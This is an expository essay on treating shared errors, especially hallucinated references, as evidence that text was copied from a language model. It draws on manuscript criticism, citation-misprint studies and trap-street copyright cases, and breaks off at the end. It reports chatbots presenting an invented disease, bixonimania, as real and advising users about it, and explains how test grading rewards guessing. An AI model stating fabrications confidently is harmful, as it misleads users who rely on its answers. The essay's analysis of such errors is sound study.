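# Shared errors and hallucinations as evidence that an idea was copied from a language model

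## What a shared error can and cannot be evidence of

When two texts contain the same mistake, it can be evidence that one author copied from the other or that both drew on a common source. Manuscript scholars use such mistakes, which they call conjunctive errors, to reconstruct how texts descend from one another, and courts have relied on them in disputes between publishers of directories and law books. Readers now apply similar reasoning to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models sometimes present false content as true. Such errors are called hallucinations, and a familiar kind is a reference to an article or court case that does not exist. Readers who find such a reference in an essay or legal brief often conclude that the author got it from a model, and some conclude that the argument came from the model too.

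The method relies on errors because correct statements are poor evidence of copying. Two people who look up the same fact will write down the same thing. There are far more ways to get a fact wrong. For example, an article begins on one page of a journal volume, but a careless author can cite any of several hundred others. Two careless authors working separately will rarely cite the same wrong page.

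A federal court in New York relied on this reasoning in *Frank Shepard Co. v. Zachary P. Taylor Pub. Co.*, a 1911 copyright case. Both companies sold lists that showed lawyers whether later decisions had affirmed, reversed or modified an earlier one. Accurate lists of this kind have to look alike, so the complainant presented 138 errors that appeared in both, including wrong page numbers, wrong volume numbers and missing citations. The defendant's editor and some of its employees testified that they had not used the rival work, but the judge found for the complainant. He quoted *List Pub. Co. v. Keller*, an earlier case about a directory of names and addresses, in which the court had called the same errors in two such publications "one of the surest tests of copying", since compilers with independent sources would probably not have made the same mistakes.

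A shared error is evidence of copying more because it is arbitrary than because it is false. In *Camaro Headquarters Inc. v. Banks* (1985), the woman who had typed one company's catalog swore that she had made several typing errors, and the same misspellings appeared in the defendant's material. The strength of that evidence depends on the misspellings. Many typists drop an "m" from "accommodate", so sharing that mistake is weak evidence of copying, while a shared wrong digit in a part number would be much stronger evidence.

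Those courts had both publications in front of them, but a suspicion that someone copied from a language model usually starts from the author's text alone. The model's answer, if there was one, is in a private account or no longer exists, so a reader can only infer that the error is shared. The reader can put a similar question to the model, but if it doesn't produce the same false reference, that proves little. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, had thirteen models generate references repeatedly and found that the false ones recurred less from run to run than the real ones.

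### How a language model comes to cite a work that does not exist

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The system writes by drawing one piece according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of writing. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, gives the example of a sentence about the year in which the Second Continental Congress signed the Declaration of Independence, where the preceding words are enough to produce "1776". When the preceding words are not enough, the system still writes something, and some continuation is still more probable than the rest and reads just as fluently.

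References are unusually prone to plausible fabrication because their form is so rigid. Xu and colleagues describe the model as combining an author name common in the field, a likely-sounding title and a prestigious venue, each of which may be fine on its own. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots gave three different titles, each plausible for a machine learning thesis, and three different years. All the titles and years were wrong, though one answer named the right university.

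Their explanation has two parts. During pretraining, the stage in which developers fit the model to its body of text, some false output is a statistical consequence of a good fit. The argument turns the model into a sorter. Take an even mix of true statements and randomly chosen false ones, and count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

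where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_sort is the share of statements that the sorter gets wrong, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. The last two terms are often small. For birthdays, for instance, there are 364 wrong dates to every right one. So wherever truth and falsehood are hard to sort, the model will produce falsehoods, and sorting is hardest for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern. For these the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data: if 20% of birthdays occur once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

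Developers also end up rewarding guesses when they tune their models to tests that award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Most tests of language models are scored this way. A guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns zero.

The birthday result does not carry over directly to references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, pointed out that books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, so their argument gives no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to false references. False references may come from obscure works, or from requests for a source on a point that nobody has written about. This is a guess, but it fits Xu and colleagues' observation that the recurring titles were famous ones, such as the "U-Net"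 paper in computer vision, and that fabrication was more common among less prominent works.

Many chatbots can now search the web and add the text of the results to the model's input before it answers. This gives the model better material, but it still usually composes the reference piece by piece. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model with access to a database may still fabricate or corrupt bibliographic data while processing the search results. Kalai and colleagues add that when a search finds nothing useful, the grading of models' answers still favors a guess.

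Measurements support this, at least for slightly older systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, 3% to 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, which suggests they never existed. "Deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, did worse on average than simpler systems (10.7% against 4.8%), but they varied widely, from 3.5% for OpenAI's agent to 13.3% for Google's. Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, which seems too confident, because a real page that vanished without being archived would count as invented.

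Some academic search tools are designed so that the model never composes the titles it cites. The librarian Aaron Tay describes one such design in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (2025). The model writes only an identifier for a document it has retrieved, and an ordinary program checks that the identifier exists and replaces it with the stored bibliographic record. This works for a closed, curated collection, but the open web presents a different problem. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about a ghost reference, which is a reference to a non-existent work that other texts have begun to repeat. The answer stated that the paper existed and pointed to a page that had cited it. In such a case, the model repeats an error that may well have started with a person.

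### Four conclusions from one false reference

Suppose two students hand in essays on the history of canals, and both cite the same article, which does not exist. A teacher might conclude any of the following:

1. A model produced the false reference.
2. The student used a model.
3. The argument around the reference came from a model.
4. The two essays are connected.

People run these together, but they need different evidence.

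The shared error is most directly evidence that the essays are connected, because students working separately would rarely cite the same non-existent article. It doesn't show how they are connected. One student may have copied from the other, or both may have used the same web page or the same model. Dates and drafts can help show who copied from whom. In *Shepard* the defendant suggested that the errors might have begun in its own predecessor's early books, which no one could find. The judge conceded that this was "not altogether improbable" for some of the errors, but ruled against the defendant because it had the burden of proof and had not met it. A court needs a rule like that to reach a verdict, but a historian with the same evidence would have to leave the origin of those particular errors unsettled.

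The claim that a model produced a faulty reference is a claim of model origin, meaning that the reference first arose in a model's output. Supporting it requires a comparison with how often people make up or garble references unaided. It also requires a date, since a reference already in print before chatbots came into general use probably has a human source. A saved chat in which the reference first appears would nearly settle whether a model produced it. None of this evidence identifies the person who used the model.

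This particular student may not have used a model, because they could have copied the reference from somebody else's bibliography. Such copying is common. In a survey by Xu and colleagues with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made bibliographic entries without checking them. Account records or an admission would be better evidence that the student used a model. So would a thorough search that turned up no earlier text containing the reference, since the student would then have had no obvious source to copy from.

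Showing that a student copied the argument requires evidence about the argument itself, such as whether it was in the student's notes before any model was open, and whether it depends on the invented article or the student added the article to a finished paragraph that lacked a footnote. The court in *Shepard* held that once a complainant proves that a rival has misused part of a work, the court may presume that he used more than appears on the surface. That is sensible for a table of citations, where one staff gathers thousands of similar entries in the same way and the errors are a rough sample of the rest. Even there, the judge declined to find that the defendant had also used the complainant's numerals for the points of law, because nobody had proved it. The parts of an essay vary much more than the entries in a table, and a student can take the thesis from a lecture and the footnotes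 from a chatbot.

### How far the evidence moves the odds

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. It multiplies the odds that one would have given beforehand:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

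In an invented example, a teacher thinks, before looking at the footnotes, that one student in five used a model for the essay, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose that 10% of essays by students who used a model contain a non-existent reference, compared with 0.2% of other essays. Such a reference is then 10/0.2 = 50 times as likely in an essay by a student who used a model. If the teacher finds one, the odds rise to 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 to 1, so the probability that the student used a model is 12.5/13.5, or about 93%.

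That is strong evidence, but it weakens quickly when either input falls:

| Prior odds that the student used a model | Ratio of 50 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (20%) | 93% | 71% | 33% |
| 1 to 19 (5%) | 72% | 34% | 10% |
| 1 to 99 (1%) | 34% | 9% | 2% |

The 0.2% needs the most care because it has to cover every way a student who didn't use a model could end up with a non-existent reference, including copying from a contaminated bibliography. If that route raised the figure to 2% and the 10% stayed the same, the ratio would drop to 5 and the teacher's 93% to 56% for the same essay.

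The likelihood ratio depends on the claim being tested. A student who copies a model-made reference from a published article is a false alarm for the claim that the student used a model, but not for the claim that a model first produced the reference. If students who took only their footnotes from a chatbot are as likely to have false references as students who took their whole argument from one, then among students who used a chatbot, a false reference has a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that the argument was copied, and does not change the odds of that claim.

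Several shared errors can be much stronger evidence than one. Two errors with a likelihood ratio of 5 each have a combined ratio of 25, provided that they arose independently under both hypotheses. The 138 errors in *Shepard* were reasonably close to independent, because they ran through several series of law reports and accumulated over successive issues. Ten false references that a student pasted from a single source are not independent, so multiplying their ratios would greatly overstate the evidence.

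Figures for a whole literature can inform a judgment about a single case, but they do not decide it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how far unmatched references in scientific papers have risen above their level before language models, and states that this excess does not classify any individual reference.

An argument that runs all the way from a false reference to a borrowed idea therefore depends on four premises:

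1. The error is rare without a model. The base rate, meaning how often people produce an error of this kind when no model is involved, has to be low, or the likelihood ratio collapses.
2. The witnesses are independent. Five papers that repeat one false reference are five pieces of evidence only if none of their authors took it from another. Conversely, two strangers who question the same model may receive the same reference without any contact between them.
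3. The descent is direct. The error passed from the model to this author, and did not come by way of a bibliography or a web page that someone else had already contaminated.
4. The error and the idea traveled together. Whoever supplied the reference also supplied the thought that it supports, which is the hardest of the four to check, because a reference either exists or does not, and an idea carries no such mark.

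## Conjunctive errors: how scholars of manuscripts prove common descent

Editors of ancient and medieval texts have worked on the first three of these premises for about two centuries. No Greek or Roman classic survives in its author's own manuscript. Scribes copied the works from earlier copies for centuries, most of those copies are lost, and the rest disagree. Before deciding what to print, an editor must work out which manuscripts descend from which, because a copy of another surviving manuscript adds no evidence of its own.

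Scholars call the usual procedure the common-error method, or Lachmann's method, after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German philologist who made it famous but did not invent it. According to *Taking the Measure of Lachmann and Bédier*, a review of a 2014 handbook, classicists often argue about particular manuscripts but almost always apply this method. Plate points out in *Mediaeval German* that Lachmann himself studied a text's history only as far as he needed to establish its wording. Someone tracing a false reference, by contrast, is interested in the history itself.

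Paul Maas reduced the method to a few pages of rules in *Textkritik* (1927). Each surviving copy is a witness, and the manuscript a scribe copies from is his exemplar. When a scribe makes a mistake, later copies of his manuscript tend to repeat it, so the mistake marks a branch of the manuscripts' family tree. Maas later named the mistakes useful for this purpose *Leitfehler*, or indicative errors. The University of Helsinki's glossary entry *Leitfehler* traces the word to *Leitfossil*, German for an index fossil, which geologists use to date a layer of rock.

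An indicative error can be conjunctive, separative or both. A conjunctive error shows that two witnesses, B and C, belong together against a third, A. The University of Antwerp's lexicon entry *error (conjunctive)* gives the definition in English as an error shared by B and C of such a kind that it is "highly improbable that B and C committed it independently of each other". A separative error shows that B does not descend from A. It is an error in A, absent from B, that no scribe working between the two could have corrected by guessing the right reading. The definition in the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)* makes this depend on how skilled critics were in the period concerned. A mistake that a ninth-century monk could not have corrected may not be separative if the copyist was a fifteenth-century scholar with good Greek.

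### Four manuscripts and five errors

Imagine four manuscripts, A to D, of an abbey's chronicle. From charters and from the sense of the passages, an editor has identified five errors in them:

| Error | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The abbot is Godwin instead of Osric | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2. A fire starts in the brewery instead of the chapel | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3. Nine words are missing in mid-sentence | no | yes | no | no |
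| 4. The fire is in the wrong year | no | no | yes | no |
| 5. The abbey's mill is in the wrong village | no | no | no | yes |

B has both of A's errors and one more. By Maas's rule, a witness descends from another surviving witness if it has all of that witness's errors and at least one of its own. The rule can fail, because B would look the same if A and B both came from a lost manuscript that A's scribe had copied perfectly. But if the nine words missing from B fill exactly one line in A, B's scribe evidently skipped that line. Maas accepts a single error of this sort as proof of descent, so the editor can then ignore B.

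A and C both have "Godwin" as the abbot instead of "Osric". The names don't look alike, so two scribes are unlikely to have made this error independently, which makes it conjunctive. Neither manuscript can descend from the other, since C's scribe would have had to guess that the fire started in the chapel, and A's scribe would have had to guess the year. Both must therefore descend from a lost manuscript, x, which already had "Godwin".

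D names the right abbot. Nobody copying from x could have guessed his name, so D does not descend from x. x does not descend from D either, because A and C put the mill in the right village and D does not. D and x must go back separately to an earlier manuscript. Maas uses "archetype" for the manuscript at which the surviving copies first divide.

```
      archetype
       /     \
      x       D
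     / \
    A   C
    |
    B
```

The example also shows that shared correct readings prove nothing about descent. C and D agree that the fire started in the chapel only because neither line of scribes changed the archetype's reading, and this can happen with any two witnesses, however distantly related. An editor who counted agreements might pair them by mistake. Where a manuscript has a correct reading and its exemplar had an error, a clever scribe may have restored the text. Maas therefore doesn't count a reading that a scribe could have guessed against a line of descent that other evidence supports.

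Suppose that the chronicle contains the sentence "He gave bread to the monks and wine to the monks' servants." A scribe writes "bread to the monks", looks back at his exemplar, finds the second "monks" instead of the first, and carries on from there. He doesn't notice the mistake because the result, "He gave bread to the monks' servants", makes sense. Editors call this an eye-skip. If the scribes of C and D both made it independently, C would share one error with A and a different one with D, and no tree in which each error arose only once could fit both. It would be worse if damage had removed the abbot's name from C, because the eye-skip would then be the only error that C shared with any other witness, and the editor would wrongly pair C with D.

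Textual critics use the term polygenesis for the independent origin of the same error in two or more places. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant* gives two tests for a good indicative error: several copyists could not easily have produced it independently, and a later copyist could not easily have corrected it. The eye-skip fails the first test, because any copyist could have left out the wine, but passes the second, because nobody could guess that it was missing. The same error can therefore be good evidence that one manuscript does not descend from another but poor evidence that two manuscripts are closely related.

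To exclude polygenesis, scholars look for a cause that every scribe would have met, such as a repeated word or a pair of similar letters. If they find one, coincidence remains a reasonable explanation. Some scholars treat this as a matter of degree and give each variant a numerical weight, similar to a likelihood ratio. Others have tried to automate part of the measurement, but according to the University of Helsinki entry, judging variants will probably remain largely a task for philologists.

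That judgment can be hard to make. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* describes three manuscripts of Thomas Aquinas's commentary on a treatise about the divine names. One has *omnia* ("all"), which the context requires, while the other two have *divina* ("divine"). The entry gives this as an example of a conjunctive error, but on its own it is a doubtful one, since a scribe copying a book about divine names would have had *divina* in mind and could have written it by mistake even if the manuscript in front of him had *omnia*. The entry adds that an editor has to consider a manuscript's overall profile. A run of other errors shared by the same two manuscripts would establish their common descent.

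### Contamination

Maas starts by assuming that every scribe copies a single exemplar and that every scribe departs from it somewhere. Contamination, the mixing of several sources in one witness, breaks the first assumption. Maas doubts that many scribes worked with two manuscripts open, because doing so is laborious. More often, he thinks, someone noted the readings of one manuscript in the margins of another, and the next scribe copied sometimes from the text and sometimes from the margin. If both older manuscripts are then lost, the surviving copy has some of the errors of each family but lacks the rest.

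Contamination and polygenesis produce the same symptom, a witness that shares errors with two groups that ought to be separate. The kind of error helps to tell them apart. Coincidence would explain an eye-skip if that were all C and D shared, but if D also had C's wrong year for the fire, someone had probably compared the two manuscripts.

Maas thought obvious damage could still help trace descent in contaminated manuscripts. Gaps pass from exemplar to copy but hardly ever spread by contamination, presumably because nobody correcting a manuscript would copy a gap from another one. This works only where such gaps exist, and in the English edition of 1958 Maas concluded that there is no remedy for contamination.

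In response, many later editors stopped insisting on a single tree. The Italian philologist Giorgio Pasquali had already argued in 1934 that many traditions are "open", meaning that readings pass between branches. Some editors have borrowed methods from evolutionary biology that draw networks, in which lines of descent can cross. Researchers at the University of Münster build a small tree for each disputed passage of the New Testament and then look for the pattern of descent that best fits them all, allowing for some coincidental agreement. Supporters of the Münster method say it gives them considerable control over contaminated traditions, while critics object that choices made at the start bias the result. Either way, the editor can say where one reading came from without claiming that the whole manuscript came from the same place.

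### Counting misprints in citations

Scientists copy references from one another's papers much as scribes copied manuscripts. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints to estimate how many scientists read the papers they cite. Their main example was a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which had about 4,300 citations. Of these, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

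Simkin and Roychowdhury first had to rule out polygenesis, in which people make the same error independently. They put the chance of accidentally repeating someone's misprint of one digit in a four-digit page number at 1 in 10,000. That is too low, because four positions with nine wrong digits each allow only 36 such misprints. Their follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, is more careful and counts just over fifty likely misprints for a typical reference. If each had a probability of one in fifty, any particular misprint should turn up about 4 times among 196 misprinted citations, but the most common one turned up 78 times. For chance to explain that, about 40% of the people who made a mistake would have had to make the same one independently.

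The next step goes from copied misprints to the share of citers who used the original, R. Of the 196 misprinted citations, 151 repeated a misprint that was already in print, so their authors had copied. If the other 45 all used the original, then, with D for the number of distinct misprints and T for the total,

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

The assumption about those 45 is too generous, since someone who copies a reference can also add a new misprint. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches the same figure without it. Each misprint was repeated an average of 151/45 ≈ 3.4 times after its first appearance. A misprinted reference looks like a correct one to anybody copying it, so correct references should be repeated about as often. Each citation taken from the original would then lead to about 3.4 copied ones, which gives R = 1/(1 + 3.4) ≈ 0.23.

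Their full model follows the citations as they accumulate. Each new citer comes across the paper in a randomly chosen work that already cites it. With probability R the citer takes the details from the original, and otherwise copies them from the citing work. Either way, the citer adds a new misprint with probability M. The total number of misprints then grows with the number of citations, N, as

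$$\frac{dT}{dN} = M + (1-R)(1-M)\,\frac{T}{N}$$

where the first term stands for new misprints and the second for old ones copied faithfully. Once the misprinted share T/N has settled to a constant value, and with D = NM for the distinct misprints, this gives

$$R = \frac{D}{T}\cdot\frac{N-T}{N-D} \approx 0.22$$

In reality the share is still rising, because the first citations are correct and misprints take time to spread. Correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.17. For twelve heavily cited papers, simulations gave values of R between 10% and 49%. If all twelve have the same R, its median estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that it is below 34%. The claim that scientists copy about 70–90% of their citations from other papers' reference lists is based on these estimates.

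The weakest step is the inference that someone who copied a reference did not read the paper. An author can study a paper carefully and still take the volume and page number from a colleague's bibliography. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rule this out and appeal to Occam's razor. They also argue that, before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, so someone who had the original had little reason to copy. That argument is weaker now that authors can paste a ready-made entry with a click. Simkin and Roychowdhury define a "reader" as anyone who consulted the original or another trusted source for the reference, so R measures where the details came from, which is less than the title of their paper claims.

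Other objections affect the number more than the principle:

- Authors repeat their own misprints from paper to paper. Two ways of correcting for this both raise the simple estimate for the 1973 paper from 23% to 29%.
- The citation database introduces errors too. Of 88 supposedly misprinted citations that they looked up, 16 were correct in the article itself.
- People also find papers directly, without going through someone else's reference list. This hardly matters for famous papers but does for obscure ones, and allowing for it gives an average of about 33% for the journal *Physical Review D*.

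The model also treats every existing citation as equally likely to be copied, although some articles have far more readers than others. One of the twelve papers had 263 misprints, of which only 32 were distinct. The model predicts fewer misprints on average, even if nobody consulted the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury attribute this to chance, since almost 5% of their simulations with R at 20% produced as many. A misprint in one widely read review article would explain it at least as well. The evidence that people copied most of the repeated misprints is still very strong, but the exact share of citers who read the original is much less certain.

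Some misprints point to the list that someone copied from. A few references were correct except for the page number, which was completely wrong. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest that the citer took it from the neighboring entry in the list. If only one published bibliography has those two entries side by side, the misprint identifies it, much as the skipped line identified A as the exemplar of B.

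The method works for words as well as numbers. They report an earlier study by Hoerman and Nowicke, who examined a passage from a book by Ortega. An article by Cole and Cole had quoted the passage with three distortions. Of seven later papers that cited the article and quoted the passage, six repeated all three. Those six evidently copied part of the content along with the reference.

Careless copying can also create references to works that do not exist. Of the 24,295 apparent papers in the citation data for *Physical Review D*, 5,735 were misprinted references to real ones.

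### The language model as a lost exemplar

Suppose that two strangers cite the same non-existent article and no earlier text mentions it. A textual critic would infer a lost exemplar. A language model seems to fit that description, since both authors could have drawn on it and the answers they received are not available for inspection. But the lost manuscript x had one fixed text, so every scribe who opened it found "Godwin". A model composes a new answer each time, so one user may get the false article, another a different false article, and a third a real one.

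This makes separative errors mostly useless. "Osric" in D showed that D did not descend from x, but a student whose essay lacks the false article may still have used the same model. The answer that student received may never have contained the false article, or the model may have had search results that supplied a real one. A correction that would have required an inspired guess from a scribe can appear in the model's next answer without anybody noticing an error.

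Conjunctive errors are still evidence of a connection between texts written with a language model, but the connection is looser. Two answers from one model resemble the work of two scribes with the same training and habits more than two copies of a page. If many questions about canals lead the model to the same false article, the error resembles an eye-skip, because one cause produced it twice. All scribes are prone to eye-skips, so a shared one isn't evidence of common descent. A false reference to which only one model is prone would still be evidence that the model was used, though it wouldn't show that the two authors had seen the same document. How much this weakens the inference depends on how often models repeat a false reference to separate users, which researchers have measured.

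Maas's assumption of a single exemplar does not fit language models well. A model draws on a vast number of texts, and its users combine the answers with their own notes, search results and other people's bibliographies. False references also lack the protection that Maas found in gaps, because they look like useful additions. A writer who is improving a bibliography has good reason to import them, and ghost references do spread in this way. A false reference may therefore have a different source from the paragraph around it, just as a marginal reading can come from a different manuscript than the main text.

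His other assumption, that every copyist makes mistakes, held for scribes but fails for anyone who copies and pastes. The editor could tell that A and C were separate copies of x because each scribe had added an error of his own. Maas warned that when a witness has no errors of its own, its exact place in the family is often impossible to determine. Two students who paste the same reference add no errors, so an investigator cannot tell from the reference whether the second student took it from the first or from the model.

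A copy must still be younger than its source, so dates remain useful. The rest of the method works again once someone saves a model's answer and passes it on, because the saved answer is a fixed text, like a manuscript. If two essays share five false references, in the same order and with the same wrong page numbers, they more probably come from one saved answer than from two separate ones.

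## Planted errors, from trap streets to an invented disease

An editor who finds the same mistake in two manuscripts has to estimate how likely two scribes were to make it independently. Publishers of maps, directories and dictionaries can avoid most of that guesswork by planting a false item in their own work and checking whether a competitor repeats it. A planted error is the strongest kind of conjunctive error because the publisher knows who invented it and when, and can choose something so arbitrary that nobody else would come up with it.

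The *New Columbia Encyclopedia* of 1975 has a famous fake entry on Lillian Virginia Mountweazel. She was supposedly a fountain designer from Bangs, Ohio, who turned to photography, published pictures of rural mailboxes and died in an explosion while on assignment for *Combustibles* magazine. Two encyclopedias might easily give the same wrong birth year for a real photographer, but they would not both invent Mountweazel independently. An editor of the *New Oxford American Dictionary* (2001) made up the noun "esquivalience", meaning the deliberate avoidance of one's official duties, and the word later turned up on Dictionary.com.

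A shared misprint in a reference is weaker evidence of copying than a shared fake photographer. A reference has so few likely misprints that two careless authors will sometimes make the same one, but they would be unlikely to invent the same photographer.

A false item has this strength only if someone planted it. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Copyright Easter Eggs*, a page for volunteers who build a free map of the world, warns that ordinary mistakes can look just like traps. For example, a "paper street" is a street that appears on a developer's plan filed with the government but is never built. Many local maps include paper streets, so two maps can share one because both mapmakers relied on the same plan. A publisher who wants to use a false street as evidence therefore needs a record of having invented it.

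### Trap streets in a Philadelphia atlas

Accurate maps all look alike, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Can you spot a town that isn't?* points out, so mapmakers have long planted false details to catch copiers. The best known is the trap street, which exists only on the map.

According to Judge Gawthrop's opinion in *Alexandria Drafting Co. v. Amsterdam* (1997), the Alexandria Drafting Company had about 200 of these traps in its maps of the Philadelphia region, mostly short dead-end streets. Five products from a local competitor, Franklin Maps, contained 81 traps in total, counting repeats. Franklin's owner, Andrew Amsterdam, admitted that his employees must have copied, and Gawthrop thought that so many traps put the copying beyond dispute.

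But the number of traps was a poor guide to how much Franklin had copied. Kenneth Easterday, who did most of the drafting for Franklin's 1993 atlas, said he was told to verify anything he took from ADC, which he did by finding the street in another source or driving out to look at it. Gawthrop found that maps from two public agencies supplied about 60% of the atlas's information and that ADC's atlases supplied most of the rest. Yet the atlas contained only four traps. Easterday's checking would explain this, since a real street passes such a check and a trap street usually doesn't. Similarly, a student who looks up every reference from a chatbot and deletes the false ones will hand in an essay with no telltale errors, however much of it came from the chatbot.

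The traps didn't show who was responsible, either. Three of the other products contained 48 traps. Amsterdam blamed these on a different employee, whom he said he had fired for copying an ADC map. Gawthrop believed Amsterdam's testimony, but the traps would have looked the same if Amsterdam had ordered the copying himself.

### Copying that the law allows

ADC still lost. Gawthrop held that Franklin had mostly copied facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and that the few original elements it had taken were insubstantial.

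He relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist wanted to use those listings in a larger directory that covered eleven service areas. When Rural refused to license them, Feist used them anyway. Its staff checked and expanded thousands of the listings, but 1,309 remained identical to Rural's. Four of these were fictitious listings that Rural had planted to detect copying.

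Those four were better evidence of copying than the other 1,305 combined, because independent research could not have turned up subscribers who didn't exist. Feist still won, because the Court found nothing original in an alphabetical list of every telephone subscriber. Justice O'Connor explained that copyright rewards originality, not the labor of collecting facts, so a compiler can protect an original selection or arrangement of facts but not the facts themselves.

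In *Nester's Map & Guide Corp. v. Hagstrom Map Co.* (1992), a dispute between two guides for New York taxi drivers, Judge Nickerson ruled that a publisher's planted errors don't get the copyright protection that fiction gets. Nester's guide gave building numbers at major cross streets, and its author had deliberately made most of them approximate, partly to catch copiers and partly to make them easier to remember. Hagstrom admitted copying from the list. Nickerson treated the false numbers as facts because Nester's had presented them as facts. He reasoned that if planted falsehoods counted as fiction, nobody could safely repeat real facts from a book, since any of them might be a trap.

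Nester's won on other grounds. The author had chosen the cross streets that would help a driver most and assigned a number to each, and Nickerson found those choices creative enough to protect the list. Hagstrom used less than half of Nester's entries (422 addresses against 920), but nearly all of its own list came from them. The planted errors therefore proved copying in all three disputes, or would have if the defendant had denied it, but whether the copying was lawful depended on what else the defendant had taken.

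### Agloe, New York

A planted error can also become true. In the 1930s, Otto G. Lindberg and Ernest Alpers of the mapmaker General Drafting Company combined their initials into "Agloe" and put a place of that name at a junction of dirt roads in the Catskill Mountains. By the usual account, Agloe later appeared on a map by the rival company Rand McNally, and General Drafting accused it of copying. Rand McNally replied that there was a real Agloe General Store at the junction. The store's owner had apparently found the name on a map General Drafting had made for the oil company Esso.

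If that account is right, Rand McNally could have learned about Agloe from an honest survey of the area. The name still originated with Lindberg and Alpers, since the store would have been called something else without their map, but it no longer showed that Rand McNally had copied them. Even when a planted error is excellent evidence of where something began, it may not show how a particular person came across it.

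### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted an error to see what chatbots would do with it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that she got the idea while teaching students about the data behind language models, and that she wanted a case that "leaves breadcrumbs throughout the whole system". Her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition with sore eyes and pink eyelids, and blamed it on blue light from screens. The name was a clue that the disease was fake, since "mania" is a psychiatric term that doesn't belong in the name of an eyelid complaint.

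The team published two blog posts on Medium in March 2024 and followed them with two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. The lead author was the fictitious Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser".

The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), went online on April 26. It claims that a program can detect the disease from photographs of eyelids with 92% accuracy, which it calls "an impressive feat as this entire paper is made up". The acknowledgments thank a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab on the USS Enterprise, and the paper credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery".

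The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), followed on May 6. It describes a randomized trial with an "r-BS design" in which "fifty made-up individuals" sat under a blue lamp for up to twelve hours a day. Some clues take a little knowledge to spot. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometers, which runs from green to red. It also reports results for people with skin types Q and Z, although the Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use runs from I to VI.

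Chatbots were already repeating the claim in April 2024. According to Smithsonian magazine, which draws on a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might indicate it.

Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others. A chatbot might call any unfamiliar disease intriguing and rare if the user brought it up, so Copilot's remark doesn't prove that the team's posts had reached Copilot. But some users had asked only about discolored eyelids and blue light. When a chatbot answered them with "bixonimania", the word must have come from the experiment, directly or indirectly.

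Arbitrary details are just as useful for tracing copying. The first preprint states that the disease affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people. Perplexity, a search engine that writes its answers with a language model, gave the same figure on April 27, the day after the preprint appeared. Companies don't retrain models overnight, so Perplexity had almost certainly found the figure by searching the web. It may have come from the preprint, or from the blog posts if they already included it.

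The claim then reached the online medical journal *Cureus*, which published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) on November 27, 2024. The paper, from a medical institute in Mullana, India, described 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark circles around the eyes. In a passage on screen time, it stated: "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". It added that research on the mechanism was underway, and cited the second preprint.

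*Cureus* retracted the paper on March 30, 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". It adds that the editorial staff no longer has confidence in the paper's accuracy or provenance, and that the authors disagree with the decision. Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint eleven days later. Its page, now headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives the reason as "fabricated and non-authentic content".

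### Did the *Cureus* authors get it from a chatbot?

It is tempting to conclude that they did. The experiment was about chatbots, chatbots had been recommending the diagnosis for months, and a doctor who had read the preprint would surely have noticed that the patients were made up. But the preprint was public, and anyone with a search engine could have found and cited it. There were at least two routes from the experiment to the journal:

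```
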